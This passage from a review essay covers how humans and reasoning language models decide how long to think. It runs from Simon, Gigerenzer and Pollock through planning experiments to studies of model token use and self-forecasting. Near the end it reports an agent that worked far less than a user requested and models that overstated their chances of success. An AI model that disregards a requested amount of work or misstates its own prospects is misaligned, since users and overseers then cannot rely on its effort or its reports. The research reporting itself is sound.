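### Simon and Gigerenzer

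Simon would not have accepted that a theory of this kind was enough. In the 1970s he distinguished substantive rationality, which means acting in a way that suits one's goals and circumstances, from procedural rationality, which means reaching a decision through appropriate deliberation. The courier who found the best route taped to her dashboard was substantively rational without deliberating. Simon wanted a theory of how agents find options, notice problems and decide what to examine, and a formula requiring them to choose the best procedure does not explain how they do any of this.

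The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has criticised the formula more directly. Economists often treat a person with limited time as optimising under constraints, which means she searches until the cost of looking further exceeds the expected benefit. Gigerenzer objects that this can require more knowledge and computation than the unlimited optimisation it was meant to replace. She has to know what further search might find, how likely each result is, and what else she could do with the time. The earlier calculations support his objection, since Weitzman's rule needs a probability distribution for every box and the best metalevel policy needs one for the result of every computation.

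A defender can reply that the formula is only a standard, which an agent can meet by following a simple rule without any calculation. But then the formula gives the agent no guidance, and somebody still has to show that the rule meets the standard.

### Plans that have no fixed rivals

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that the idea of an optimal plan fails for agents with many goals. He first observes that agents often can't choose actions one at a time. Suppose a one-ton truck must deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once risks breaking its springs, but may still be better than any other single trip, since every other trip delivers only half the cargo. Two separate trips would be better still, but the driver will see this only if she compares plans, or groups of actions.

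Pollock came to think that choosing the plan with the highest expected value fails because plans differ in scope, though he had described people as comparing competing plans this way in an earlier chapter, *Planning Agents*. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering to office 1 is worth 10 and delivering to office 2 is worth 8. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery is worth 13, which is more than delivering to office 1 alone. But office 1 is still the better choice, because delivering there and then recharging is worth 15. The robot can nearly always extend a plan with steps towards some other goal, so almost every plan has a better rival.

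Pollock argues against forbidding comparisons between plans that serve different goals, because this would also rule out the two-trip plan for the gold and silver, which combines two unrelated deliveries. There is also no natural list of rivals to compare. Suppose a bride wants one borrowed thing and one blue thing. A borrowed blue brooch competes with a borrowed white scarf and with a blue ribbon she owns, but the scarf and the ribbon don't compete with each other, since together they give her both things.

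Complete plans for the rest of an agent's life would be comparable, since nothing could be added to them, but no agent could construct one. If an agent distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no features of its situation, it can meet about 10⁹⁰ different situations, and a complete plan must cover all of them. Pollock gives an example with 300 blocks on a table, half of them greasy on average. Pushing a block's button costs $2 and always removes the block unless it is greasy, in which case it has a one in ten chance of working. Each removed block earns $100, looking at the table costs $1, and the agent has 300 chances to push a button. A planner that prepared for every state of knowledge it could reach would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁰ states. People quickly see that they should push each button once and never look, which earns $15,900 on average.

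Pollock's alternative is called locally global planning. The agent's master plan consists of all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. Unlike a complete plan for life, it covers only the situations the agent has considered. The agent judges a change $C$ to its master plan $M$ by the difference it makes to the expected value of the whole:

$$\text{MEV}(C, M) = EV(M \,\Delta\, C) - EV(M)$$

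Here $M \,\Delta\, C$ is the master plan after the change. The agent should make the change if this difference is positive. A change can remove some plans and add others at the same time. For instance, a driver who finds cheaper petrol must drop the old stop as she adds the new one, or she will visit two petrol stations. The agent keeps improving its master plan rather than looking for the best one, and acts on the current version when the time comes. Unlike a satisficer, it will replace even a good plan if it finds a better one.

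The argument about scope holds for isolated plans, but a defender of maximisation has a good reply. The robot's ranking reversed only because one delivery included recharging and the other didn't. If the robot assumes that it will recharge in either case, office 1 wins by 15 to 13. It can compare partial plans by estimating how well things will go overall after each, without planning everything it will do later. Pollock's own rule is similar, because the agent judges each change in light of everything else it intends. If the agent then picks the best of the changes it has thought of, it is also maximising expected value in a limited way.

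Pollock also argues that there may be no best master plan, because further reasoning might keep finding better ones forever. Counting the cost of thinking can resolve this. Suppose a plan is worth $1 - 1/n$ after $n$ refinements. No plan is best, because another refinement always improves it. But if we subtract 0.01 for each refinement, the agent should stop after ten, with a net value of 0.8.

Pollock gives only a tentative account of how an agent using locally global planning finds changes to consider, and his principle doesn't specify when the agent should stop thinking and act. An agent that accepts every change with a higher estimated value will also eventually accept one that only looks like an improvement. That mistake will tend to stay because its high estimated value makes it hard to replace.

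### Options the agent has never thought of

All these formulas, including Lipman's, assume that the agent has some opinion about every option in the set. The courier may never have thought of leaving six parcels at a corner shop for customers to collect. She can't assign a value to this plan, or to simulating it, until the idea occurs to her.

She can still decide whether to look for new ideas. If 2 of her past 20 searches each found an idea that saved 30 minutes, another search should save her about three minutes on average, so a one-minute search is worth doing. The theory can then include unknown options as a single category, "something I haven't thought of". But the estimate assumes that new ideas turn up at a steady rate, and in an unfamiliar job she has no record of past searches to base it on.

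A new idea can also reveal possibilities to which an agent had given no probability. The standard method of learning from evidence moves probability between possibilities the agent already recognises, and has no rule for adding one. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the agent keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If it thought two outcomes had chances of 60% and 40%, and now gives a third outcome 20%, the first two become 48% and 32%. Their rule doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get.

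Even familiar options are hard to list correctly. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) points out that an option should contain nothing the agent is unsure of, yet the options together should distinguish every act available to it. These demands often conflict. "Take the ring road" is not a proper option for the courier if the road may be closed, while "try to take the ring road" may cover several different things she could do. Schwarz proposes adding "virtual" options to the model of the agent. So the set under the "arg max" depends partly on how the theorist describes the problem.

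### Which disagreements matter

Part of this dispute is about what "maximising expected utility" means. If it means comparing every option, no bounded agent does it, and Simon, Gigerenzer and Pollock are right to reject it. If it means having the program or policy that does best on average after all costs, a satisficer, an agent that sticks to its plans or one that follows a crude rule can be a maximiser. People who agree on the probabilities, the costs and the available programs will recommend the same behaviour, even if they describe it differently.

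The two approaches differ on what to build when the agent doesn't know these things. A maximiser would start with a prior over what search might find and choose the best policy given that prior. Simon would use an adjustable rule that needs no prior. In the earlier example, the adjustable rule did slightly worse than the best fixed level when the agent had the range of values right, but it still ended the search when no option could reach that level. A maximiser who had considered both ranges could have allowed for them, so the choice depends on how likely the agent is to have overlooked a possibility that matters.

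There is also disagreement about what should happen as the cost of thinking falls. If that cost is the only reason to limit a search, the agent should search more widely whenever it falls. In the earlier model, one plan in 10,000 is disastrous but always gets the top rating. Suppose the agent doesn't know such plans exist and trusts its ratings. If the cost is 0.05 per plan examined, it examines about 13 plans on average and chooses a disaster about one time in 800. If the cost is 1,000 times lower, it holds out for a much higher rating and chooses a disaster about 41% of the time. An agent that knew about these plans could account for them and keep its search short, and it would still be maximising expected utility.

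## Do people limit and time their planning sensibly?

People constantly decide which plans to consider and when to stop thinking, and almost nobody calculates the value of a computation first. Psychologists have tested how close ordinary planning comes to the best use of limited time and attention by studying which plans come to mind, which lines of thought people abandon, what they leave out of a problem, and how long they think.

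### The best strategy for a limited mind

Many of these researchers use a method that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths named resource-rational analysis. An early application to planning, *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, derives models of people's strategies from the assumption that people use their limited mental resources rationally. The researchers describe a task, the mental steps a person could take, and the cost of each step. They then work out the best strategy:

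$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; E[U(h)] - E[\text{cost}(h)]$$

Here $h$ is a strategy, $H$ is the set of strategies a human mind could carry out, $U(h)$ is the value of the resulting choice, and $\text{cost}(h)$ is the time and effort $h$ takes. If people behave differently from $h^{*}$, the researchers revise their assumptions about the mind's limits and test the new version.

The formula resembles bounded optimality, but psychologists use the best strategy as a hypothesis about what people already do, not as a goal for designers.

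### Which plans come to mind

Someone deciding what to cook thinks of only a few of the possible dishes. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that such options usually come to mind with some evaluation attached. In *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice*, Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016) proposed that people choose in two stages. Habit first supplies a few actions that have generally worked well, regardless of the present situation. The person then compares only these actions by thinking about how well each would work now.

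Suppose you are cooking for a guest with a sore jaw. Steak may come to mind because your guests usually like it, but you reject it as soon as you think about chewing. You also think of soup, and choose that. Calling dishes to mind takes little effort because it reuses old evaluations. Judging whether they suit this guest takes more, but you only do it for a few dishes.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues later tested the idea in nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. They report in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* that an action's past success influenced whether people thought of it, even when that success was irrelevant to the task. When people chose among the actions they had thought of, they relied on what the task required.

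Past success is a crude filter, but even a weak filter can be useful, as in the earlier example with 1,000 plans.

In a 2019 review, Phillips, Morris and Cushman argued that the actions people consider by default are likely and generally good. If so, people will tend to overlook actions that are usually bad but happen to be right this time. The courier, for example, might not think of driving to her most distant address first, even on a morning when the road there closes at ten.

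Considering only a few plans could also protect people from their own errors of judgement. If the courier draws a few ideas independently from her habits and takes the one she rates highest, the best-of-n guarantee limits her risk of choosing a plan she wrongly rates highly. The guarantee is weak if her habits often suggest such plans, and the experiments were not designed to test whether people gain this protection.

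### Stopping at a loss

When people imagine a course of action and come to something unpleasant, they may stop imagining what follows. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people do this even when the next step would make up for the loss. The 46 volunteers learned a network of six positions, each offering two moves with a fixed gain or loss. They then had to plan sequences of two to eight moves, choosing among up to 256 possibilities, and their pay depended partly on the result. Some moves brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group, while the largest gain was always 140.

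The researchers modelled the value that a person assigns to a move as

$$Q = r + (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{next}}$$

where $r$ is the immediate gain or loss and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the value of the best continuation. $\gamma$ is the probability that the person stops thinking at that point and treats everything afterwards as worth nothing. It could be different after a large loss. Suppose a loss of 70 leads to a gain of 140. The two moves together are worth 70, but if $\gamma$ is 0.5, they seem to be worth −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0. The person would then prefer a safe alternative worth 20.

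For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability that they stopped looking ahead was higher after a large loss than after other moves. A model in which people always looked ahead to the end matched 77% of their choices, compared with 91% for the best model, which included extra stopping after large losses and an attraction to positions that had led to gains before. The volunteers also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but this did not explain why they ignored what came after a loss.

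In the group with losses of 140, stopping the search at a large loss never reduced anyone's earnings, because there was always an equally good sequence that avoided the loss. In the group with losses of 70, stopping often reduced earnings, yet these volunteers were no less likely to do it. Huys and colleagues concluded that people stop by reflex, regardless of how it affects their earnings.

The volunteers could sometimes overcome the reflex. Those facing losses of 70 often accepted the loss in a three-move problem, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. The reflex can also be a good policy overall if large losses in everyday life rarely lead to larger gains, because stopping at them then saves a lot of thought and misses little. The session lasted only an hour and a half, which may be too short to unlearn the reflex.

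### The order of thoughts

Huys and colleagues had to infer people's thoughts from their moves, but in 2022 another group of psychologists made the planning visible. Their 95 participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web in which each stop was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Participants could reveal a stop's hidden value by clicking on it, starting with the nearest stops and working outwards, but had to wait three seconds after each click. Each click stood for a computation, and the researchers could calculate the best metalevel policy for any penalty per click.

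Participants earned 0.92 points less per round than they could have at best with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. This was about 84% of the possible gain over random clicking. They usually explored whichever path looked best so far, as the best policy also does in this task. They tended to stop when one path was clearly ahead of the next best, but gave this lead less weight than they should have.

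In a second experiment, 298 participants chose among four separate paths with five stops each. The researchers varied where the large gains and losses could be, which changed the best order of search.

| Location of large gains and losses | Best order of search |
|---|---|
| First stop of each path | Check the first stop on every path |
| Any stop | Follow whichever path looks best so far |
| Last stop of each path | Follow one path to its end before trying another |

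In the last case, the final stop was worth 20 two-thirds of the time and −40 otherwise, while every other stop was worth 1 or −1. Someone who finds a 20 can stop searching immediately, because another path is unlikely to be much better. Participants changed the order in which they searched to suit each version of the task.

In a third experiment, participants could click on any stop at any time. When the largest values lay at the end, they tended to look there first. But when values at every distance had the same range, they preferred to work forwards from the start. They had already revealed the preceding stop in 92.4% of their clicks, compared with 75.5% under the best policy. This preference reduced their performance only slightly.

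A person following the myopic rule, which considers only the next computation, would have earned fewer points than the participants could have earned, and the rule also predicted their clicks poorly. So people seem to take into account that they can keep thinking after the next computation. However, the participants had two advantages that someone buying a first house lacks. The screen kept a record of every value they had revealed, and they practised on many similar problems with immediate feedback.

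### Leaving out the details

People can also make planning easier by ignoring parts of the problem. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) studied which parts people ignore. In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle.

The researchers call a simplified picture of the maze a construal. If $c$ is the set of obstacles that it includes, its value is

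$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan for the simplified maze, $U(\pi_c)$ measures how well that plan works in the real maze, and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles included. Each step through the maze subtracts 1 from $U$. The planner should include an obstacle if ignoring it would add four steps to her route, and leave out any obstacle that makes no difference to her route.

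Ho and colleagues classified the 84 obstacles by whether the model was more likely than not to include them, and again by whether people's average awareness of them was above the scale's midpoint. The two classifications had a correlation of 0.52. To test whether people simply notice whatever is near their path, the researchers designed further mazes in which some distant obstacles affected the route. In a memory test with 78 people, the model again helped predict which obstacles they remembered.

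The researchers then compared these results with results from 88 people who only looked at the mazes and 80 who followed a marked path without planning. Neither looking nor moving fully explained what the planners remembered. The model also remained useful after the researchers allowed for ten other explanations, including several based on distance.

The researchers found the best construal by planning with all 128 combinations of obstacles and testing each plan in the real maze, which takes more work than the construal saves. They don't claim that people do this. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs much less computation. The planner begins to simulate a route, looks at the places the simulation leads to, and adds an object to her mental picture only when she sees that it could matter. The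 model includes few objects but still makes useful predictions. However, the method depends on the important objects being in view, so the courier could not discover a closed bridge this way by studying an old map.

### Thinking time in online chess

Chess players have to divide a limited amount of time among their moves. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million games played on the website Lichess in 2019. They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate what a player could gain by thinking:

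$$\Delta U = U(m_{15}) - U(m_1)$$

Here $m_1$ is the best move Stockfish finds by looking one move ahead, and $m_{15}$ is the best it finds by looking about 15 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. $U$ is the estimated chance of winning after the move, ignoring the clock. If both searches return the same move, the gain from thinking is zero.

Players thought longer when they had more to gain from thinking. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking could raise their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it could not help. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds.

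Players can't know how much they will gain from thinking about a position until they have thought about it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the average gain a player could expect while unsure how good each move was. This estimate predicted thinking times better. Players spent longer on uncertain positions even when Stockfish's first choice turned out to be the best move, which is reasonable because they couldn't have known it would.

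Chess players sensibly think longer when there is more to gain, but the adjustment isn't large. Within individual games, the correlation between possible gain and thinking time was only about 0.1 to 0.2, and it was modestly higher for stronger players. An economist who examined millions of Lichess moves also concluded that players adjust their attention less than is optimal.

Silicon Canals, a news site, describes a chess study in which players with more time overall made better moves, but the moves they spent longest on tended to be worse. Players think longer in difficult positions, where they are more likely to make a mistake anyway, so the second result doesn't show that long thought leads to bad moves.

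Thinking about a move can also help a player in later games, and a measure based only on the current position misses this benefit. Schut, Russek and colleagues report that players who think for longer learn more (*Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*). Time that seems excessive for the current move may therefore be worthwhile as practice.

Stronger players also seem to look further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) fitted a search model to people's choices in a four-in-a-row board game and estimated that planning depth increases with expertise. But some psychologists think chess experts can search deeper because they recognise familiar groups of pieces and the moves that go with them. Looking six moves ahead while considering three options at each step takes the same effort as looking two moves ahead while considering 27. A novice therefore can't play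 like an expert just by deciding to look further ahead.

### Can the right costs justify anything?

Critics of resource-rational analysis object that researchers can make almost any behaviour look optimal by assuming suitable costs. In the earlier search among options worth between 0 and 1, accepting anything above 0.5 is optimal if each look costs 0.125, and holding out for 0.9 is optimal if each look costs 0.005. We therefore can't tell from a person's standard alone whether they are searching badly.

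Defenders reply that a cost estimated in one situation must also predict what people do in another. Suppose someone whose options range from 0 to 1 accepts anything above 0.8, which implies a cost of 0.02 per look. If the options now range from 0 to 2 and a look costs the same, she should raise her standard to about 1.72. If she keeps accepting anything above 80% of the maximum, now 1.6, she will take an option worth 1.65, contrary to the prediction.

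Ho and colleagues went some way towards meeting the objection by registering their predictions before they tested them. Russek and colleagues went further and measured the cost of time without using thinking times. They compared how often players in similar positions won with more or less time on the clock. Let $V(T,U)$ be the chance of winning with $T$ seconds left and a position worth $U$. Spending $t$ seconds to improve the position by $\Delta U$ is worthwhile if

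$$V(T-t,\; U+\Delta U) \;\ge\; V(T,U)$$

A player who follows this rule will spend more time as the possible gain grows, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Real players did the same. The rule also implies that players should speed up as their time runs out, but they were slowest when they had an intermediate amount left. One likely reason is that people play memorised openings quickly, while Stockfish treats each opening position as a new problem.

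In the spider experiments, the researchers estimated the cost of a click from each participant's own behaviour, so the results are better evidence that people clicked in a sensible order than that they clicked the right number of times. The researchers suggested that people prefer working forwards because thinking about a plan in another order takes extra effort. This may be true, but unless someone measures that effort separately, it is the kind of explanation the critics object to.

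Gigerenzer and his followers prefer to explain behaviour by simple rules that suit a particular environment, without assuming that anything is optimal. The spider researchers tested many combinations of such rules. The best metalevel policy described people's behaviour better than the rules did in seven of eight environments, including one in which people planned a road trip. When the researchers gave the rules better ways to decide when to stop, the rules described behaviour much more accurately, and did so better than the policy in two environments. People may therefore be following simple rules that happen to come close to the best policy in these tasks.

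Even an accurate measure of the burden of thinking would not settle whether someone is planning well. Suppose a person stops thinking through a plan when she comes to a loss, because thinking about the loss is painful. If the pain counts against further thinking, stopping may be optimal, but she may still wish she could bear to continue. Resource-rational analysis can help explain her behaviour, but it does not show that she should keep the habit.

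### Should other agents plan the same way?

A strategy that suits people may not suit an agent with different limits. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces many features of human thought to three limits: short lives, a fixed amount of brain power, and no way to copy the contents of one brain directly into another. For example, these limits lead people to divide problems into subgoals, which an agent with enough computing power wouldn't need.

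Griffiths compares how people and computers solve a Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using memorised routines and intermediate goals such as completing one side. A computer with a huge table of solutions never needs more than 20 moves and doesn't need to complete a side first. Griffiths expects AI systems to share such human traits only when they face the same limits. A program that has to respond within a second, such as one driving a car, may still need shortcuts like ours.

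The cube is easy to evaluate, because anyone can check whether it is solved. The planning experiments mostly gave people reliable information too. Every click in the spider's web revealed the true value of a stop, so a participant who didn't mind waiting could safely have revealed all 16. The mazes were also accurate. These experiments therefore test how people respond to the time and effort that thinking takes, but not whether they search less when a wider search would turn up more errors. Chess players do misjudge positions, but Russek and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking by assuming that it reveals the true value of each move. An experimenter could test how people deal with errors by falsifying some of the values revealed in the spider's web, especially the highest ones. Participants might then search less widely, check the surprising values, or simply take the path with the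 highest total.

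## Do language models spend their thinking where it pays?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before it answers. It may try an approach, check a step, find a mistake and start again, often out of the user's sight. It produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every token takes time and costs money, so the model has to stop at some point and answer with what it has.

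The user can set how long a language model reasons by choosing an effort level, a router can send easy requests to a faster model, or the model can adjust the length itself. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites developers' documentation for examples of the first two: OpenAI's reasoning models accept effort settings from none to max, and GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons. The choice has a large effect on the bill, as reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost in the runs that *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) examined.

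### A reward for useful reasoning

The most direct application of metareasoning theory to these models is *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, from October 2024. Its method, RaM, gives a piece of reasoning $z$ the reward

$$R(z) = \log P(y \mid x, z) - \log P(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the correct answer, and $P$ is the probability the model gives that answer with or without the reasoning. $\ell(z)$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. Before the length penalty, reasoning that raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 80% scores about 2.1, while reasoning that raises it from 80% to 90% scores only 0.12.

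An agent forecasts the value of computation before it thinks. RaM instead measures the gain afterwards, using the correct answer, so it works only in training. The model has to use many such measurements to learn when reasoning is likely to help.

In each round of training, the model writes four pieces of reasoning for every practice question. The researchers keep those with above-average rewards for that question and train the original model to imitate them. The resulting model then writes the reasoning for the next round. The researchers ran five rounds on up to 4,096 questions about science, everyday knowledge, mathematics and logic. The probability of answering correctly without reasoning is the same for all four attempts at a question, so it cancels out when the researchers compare their rewards. In effect, training favours short reasoning that still makes the right answer likely, but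 it doesn't directly compare reasoning with answering immediately.

The table shows results for two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. STaR is an earlier method that trains a model on any reasoning that led to a correct answer.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Prompting with worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| 3 billion | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
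| 3 billion | RaM | 50.1% | 171 |
| 8 billion | Prompting with worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| 8 billion | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| 8 billion | RaM | 63.5% | 146 |

RaM wrote 23% to 32% fewer tokens than STaR. Its accuracy was slightly higher, but the margins of error overlap.

A model could achieve such savings by reasoning less about every question. To check for this, the researchers counted a question as easy if the model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model wrote half as much on easy questions as on hard ones with RaM, and about a third less with STaR. The larger model wrote 36% less on easy questions with either method. So RaM made the smaller model more selective, but it made the larger one briefer on both easy and hard questions.

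These experiments look small now that developers have used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to train models that can write thousands of tokens per question. According to DeepSeek's figures, which *Exstill* cites, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash writes about 4,600 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, at an effort setting of 25, and 11,400 at a setting of 100. Newer methods still reward correct answers and penalise length, but they do so within this kind of training and adjust the penalty to the question.

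### Where longer thinking helps

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled 64 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics questions from three open models, Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. They grouped the questions by how often the model got them right, then compared accuracy across reasoning lengths. Length made little difference on questions that the model got right more than three quarters of the time, or at most a quarter of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as in the average correct answer, and lower when it was much shorter or longer.

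This agrees with the earlier calculation of stopping times, in which an agent should think longer about harder problems only up to a point. It also means that length can matter for only a few questions. The researchers counted only 48 of the 1,819 questions in the middle group for the largest model, and 118 for the smallest. However, no answer could exceed 16,384 tokens, so a model might still solve a question that looks hopeless here if it could think for much longer.

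On multiple-choice questions, *ReasonLab* (2026) found that turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Raising the token budget eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192, added only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four families of models. One reason is that the budget only sets a maximum, and the models stopped well short of the larger one. At the medium setting, they wrote 590 to 1,611 tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of the budget.

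Harder tests leave more room for improvement. On eight reasoning benchmarks, DeepSeek's model averaged 67.1% at the lower effort setting and 76.3% at the higher one, which used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

Extra time has also had mixed results for agents that use tools and work for minutes or hours. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 222 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. They asked each agent to spend three different lengths of time on each task, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Agents scored higher when asked for the longest time than for the shortest on only 23% to 25% of tasks, and scored the same on nearly two thirds. Some gains were large. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to spend 15 minutes and 100% when asked to spend an hour.

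The agents differed in how closely they followed these requests. When asked to work 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times. Fable usually stopped when the task seemed finished, except on open-ended work such as optimising a program, where there is always more to improve. But asking for more time improved Fable's score on at least as large a share of tasks as it did Astra's. Fable's habit wastes less time if only the result matters, but it is a nuisance for a user who wants a full hour of work.

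A model can also put too much of its reasoning into the wrong part of a task. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b played a game in which it gathered evidence and then drew a conclusion. At high effort, it wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per round while gathering evidence and 2,000 to 5,000 when drawing a conclusion. Reasoning reduced its losses by 3.0 percentage points in the first phase and 10.9 in the second. This suggests poor allocation but doesn't prove it, because the best division depends on how much another thousand tokens would help in each phase, not on the average gain.

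### People give up, models carry on

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared people with six open reasoning models on the same problems. On a set of visual puzzles, the models tended to write more about those that took people longer. The correlation was weak, between 0.16 and 0.30, but it shows that the models respond to difficulty roughly as people do.

On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones. Some people who failed had made only a few changes to the puzzle grid, which suggests they gave up early. The models' failed attempts contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful attempts of similar length.

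Reasoning at length and then failing isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent has to decide whether to continue before it knows the outcome. Wang also had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is mostly between different models. When he analysed each model separately on a test of relational reasoning, its successful attempts were longer than its failed ones. He proposes randomly assigning the same model different token budgets on the same question to measure directly how much the extra reasoning helps.

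### Can longer thinking make an answer worse?

Long reasoning often ends in a wrong answer, but as with slow chess moves, difficulty alone could explain this. A better test is to vary the length of the reasoning and measure accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) did this with questions about what the characters in a story believe, cutting off the model's reasoning at various limits. On one benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter version did best with 2,000. On another benchmark, the larger model did best with 1,000. Longer reasoning can therefore lower accuracy, and the best limit depends on the model and the task.

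He and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model to reason more briefly by rewarding correct answers and deducting an amount proportional to the length of its reasoning. On many questions that the original model had answered correctly between a quarter and half of the time, the trained model was both briefer and more accurate. The researchers think that the original model often found the right approach and then strayed from it by adding unnecessary steps. But the training also rewarded correct answers, so shorter reasoning may not explain all of the improvement in accuracy.

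### Training a model to choose its own length

Under the same length penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning became shorter at first, then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. He and colleagues suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. Rewarding length didn't work well either. It produced longer reasoning, but later in training much of the additional text was repetitive.

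The paper's own method, CARE, decides separately for each question whether to encourage longer or shorter reasoning. During training, the model writes 16 answers to a question, and CARE compares the accuracy of the eight shortest with that of the eight longest. It penalises length on that question if the short answers are more accurate and rewards length if the long ones are. If the two groups are equally accurate, the reward depends only on correctness. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over four mathematics tests.

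| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| ALP, with a smaller length penalty on harder questions | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| DAST, with a token budget that depends on difficulty | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

CARE used 38% fewer tokens than the original model, but only 11% fewer than training on correctness alone. The simpler training achieved about four fifths of CARE's saving, probably because its fixed limit of 6,144 tokens per answer taught the model to be brief. Of the two methods that adjusted for difficulty, one did little better than this and the other did much worse, as one might expect if the hardest questions gain little from longer answers.

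Part of CARE's gain in accuracy may also come from finishing more answers within the token limit. On one AIME test, the original model averaged nearly 13,000 tokens per answer with a limit of 16,384, so it probably hit the limit on many questions.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model to make a simpler choice. Its first token selects an immediate answer, brief reasoning or extended reasoning, each with its own token limit. This reduced the average response from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. Without further training, it shortened responses to the school mathematics problems of GSM8K by 76%, and the model was more accurate on them than alternatives with responses of similar length. But the model must choose before it starts work on the problem, whereas the best metalevel policies decide again after each result.

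### Does a model know how well it is doing?

A model that decides how long to work on a task needs to predict whether it will succeed and how much computation the task will take. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks. All the models overestimated their success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve.

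The researchers then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it solved the task and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts despite its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half, and its profit rose.

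The models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility under their own forecasts. They chose badly because those forecasts were too optimistic. The courier had the same problem with her map, but here the faulty estimate is of the models' own ability.

Working on a task didn't reliably correct these forecasts. Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair real software and asked for a new forecast after each step. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence rose slowly even on tasks they would fail. The reasoning models did no better than the others. A model that overestimates its chance of success has little reason to abandon a failing approach.

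Those models are now old, but newer work finds the same tendency. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Forecasts made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the model to look for bugs in the work produced the best-calibrated forecasts. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which tested models on command-line tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

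Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked some of the newest models to forecast how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then compared each forecast with the length of a separate run that had no time limit. Fable's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6, Astra's by 2.9 and Sol's by 3.8. Most were too long, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take. The models were much better at estimating the length of a run afterwards, but they relied on timestamps and similar clues in the record. Without these, the typical error was a factor of about 2.6 for Fable and Astra and 5.4 for Sol.

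An agent that used both kinds of forecast to decide whether to attempt a task would overestimate its chance of success and usually the time required. The first error would make it too willing to attempt the task and the second too reluctant, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### What the model thinks about

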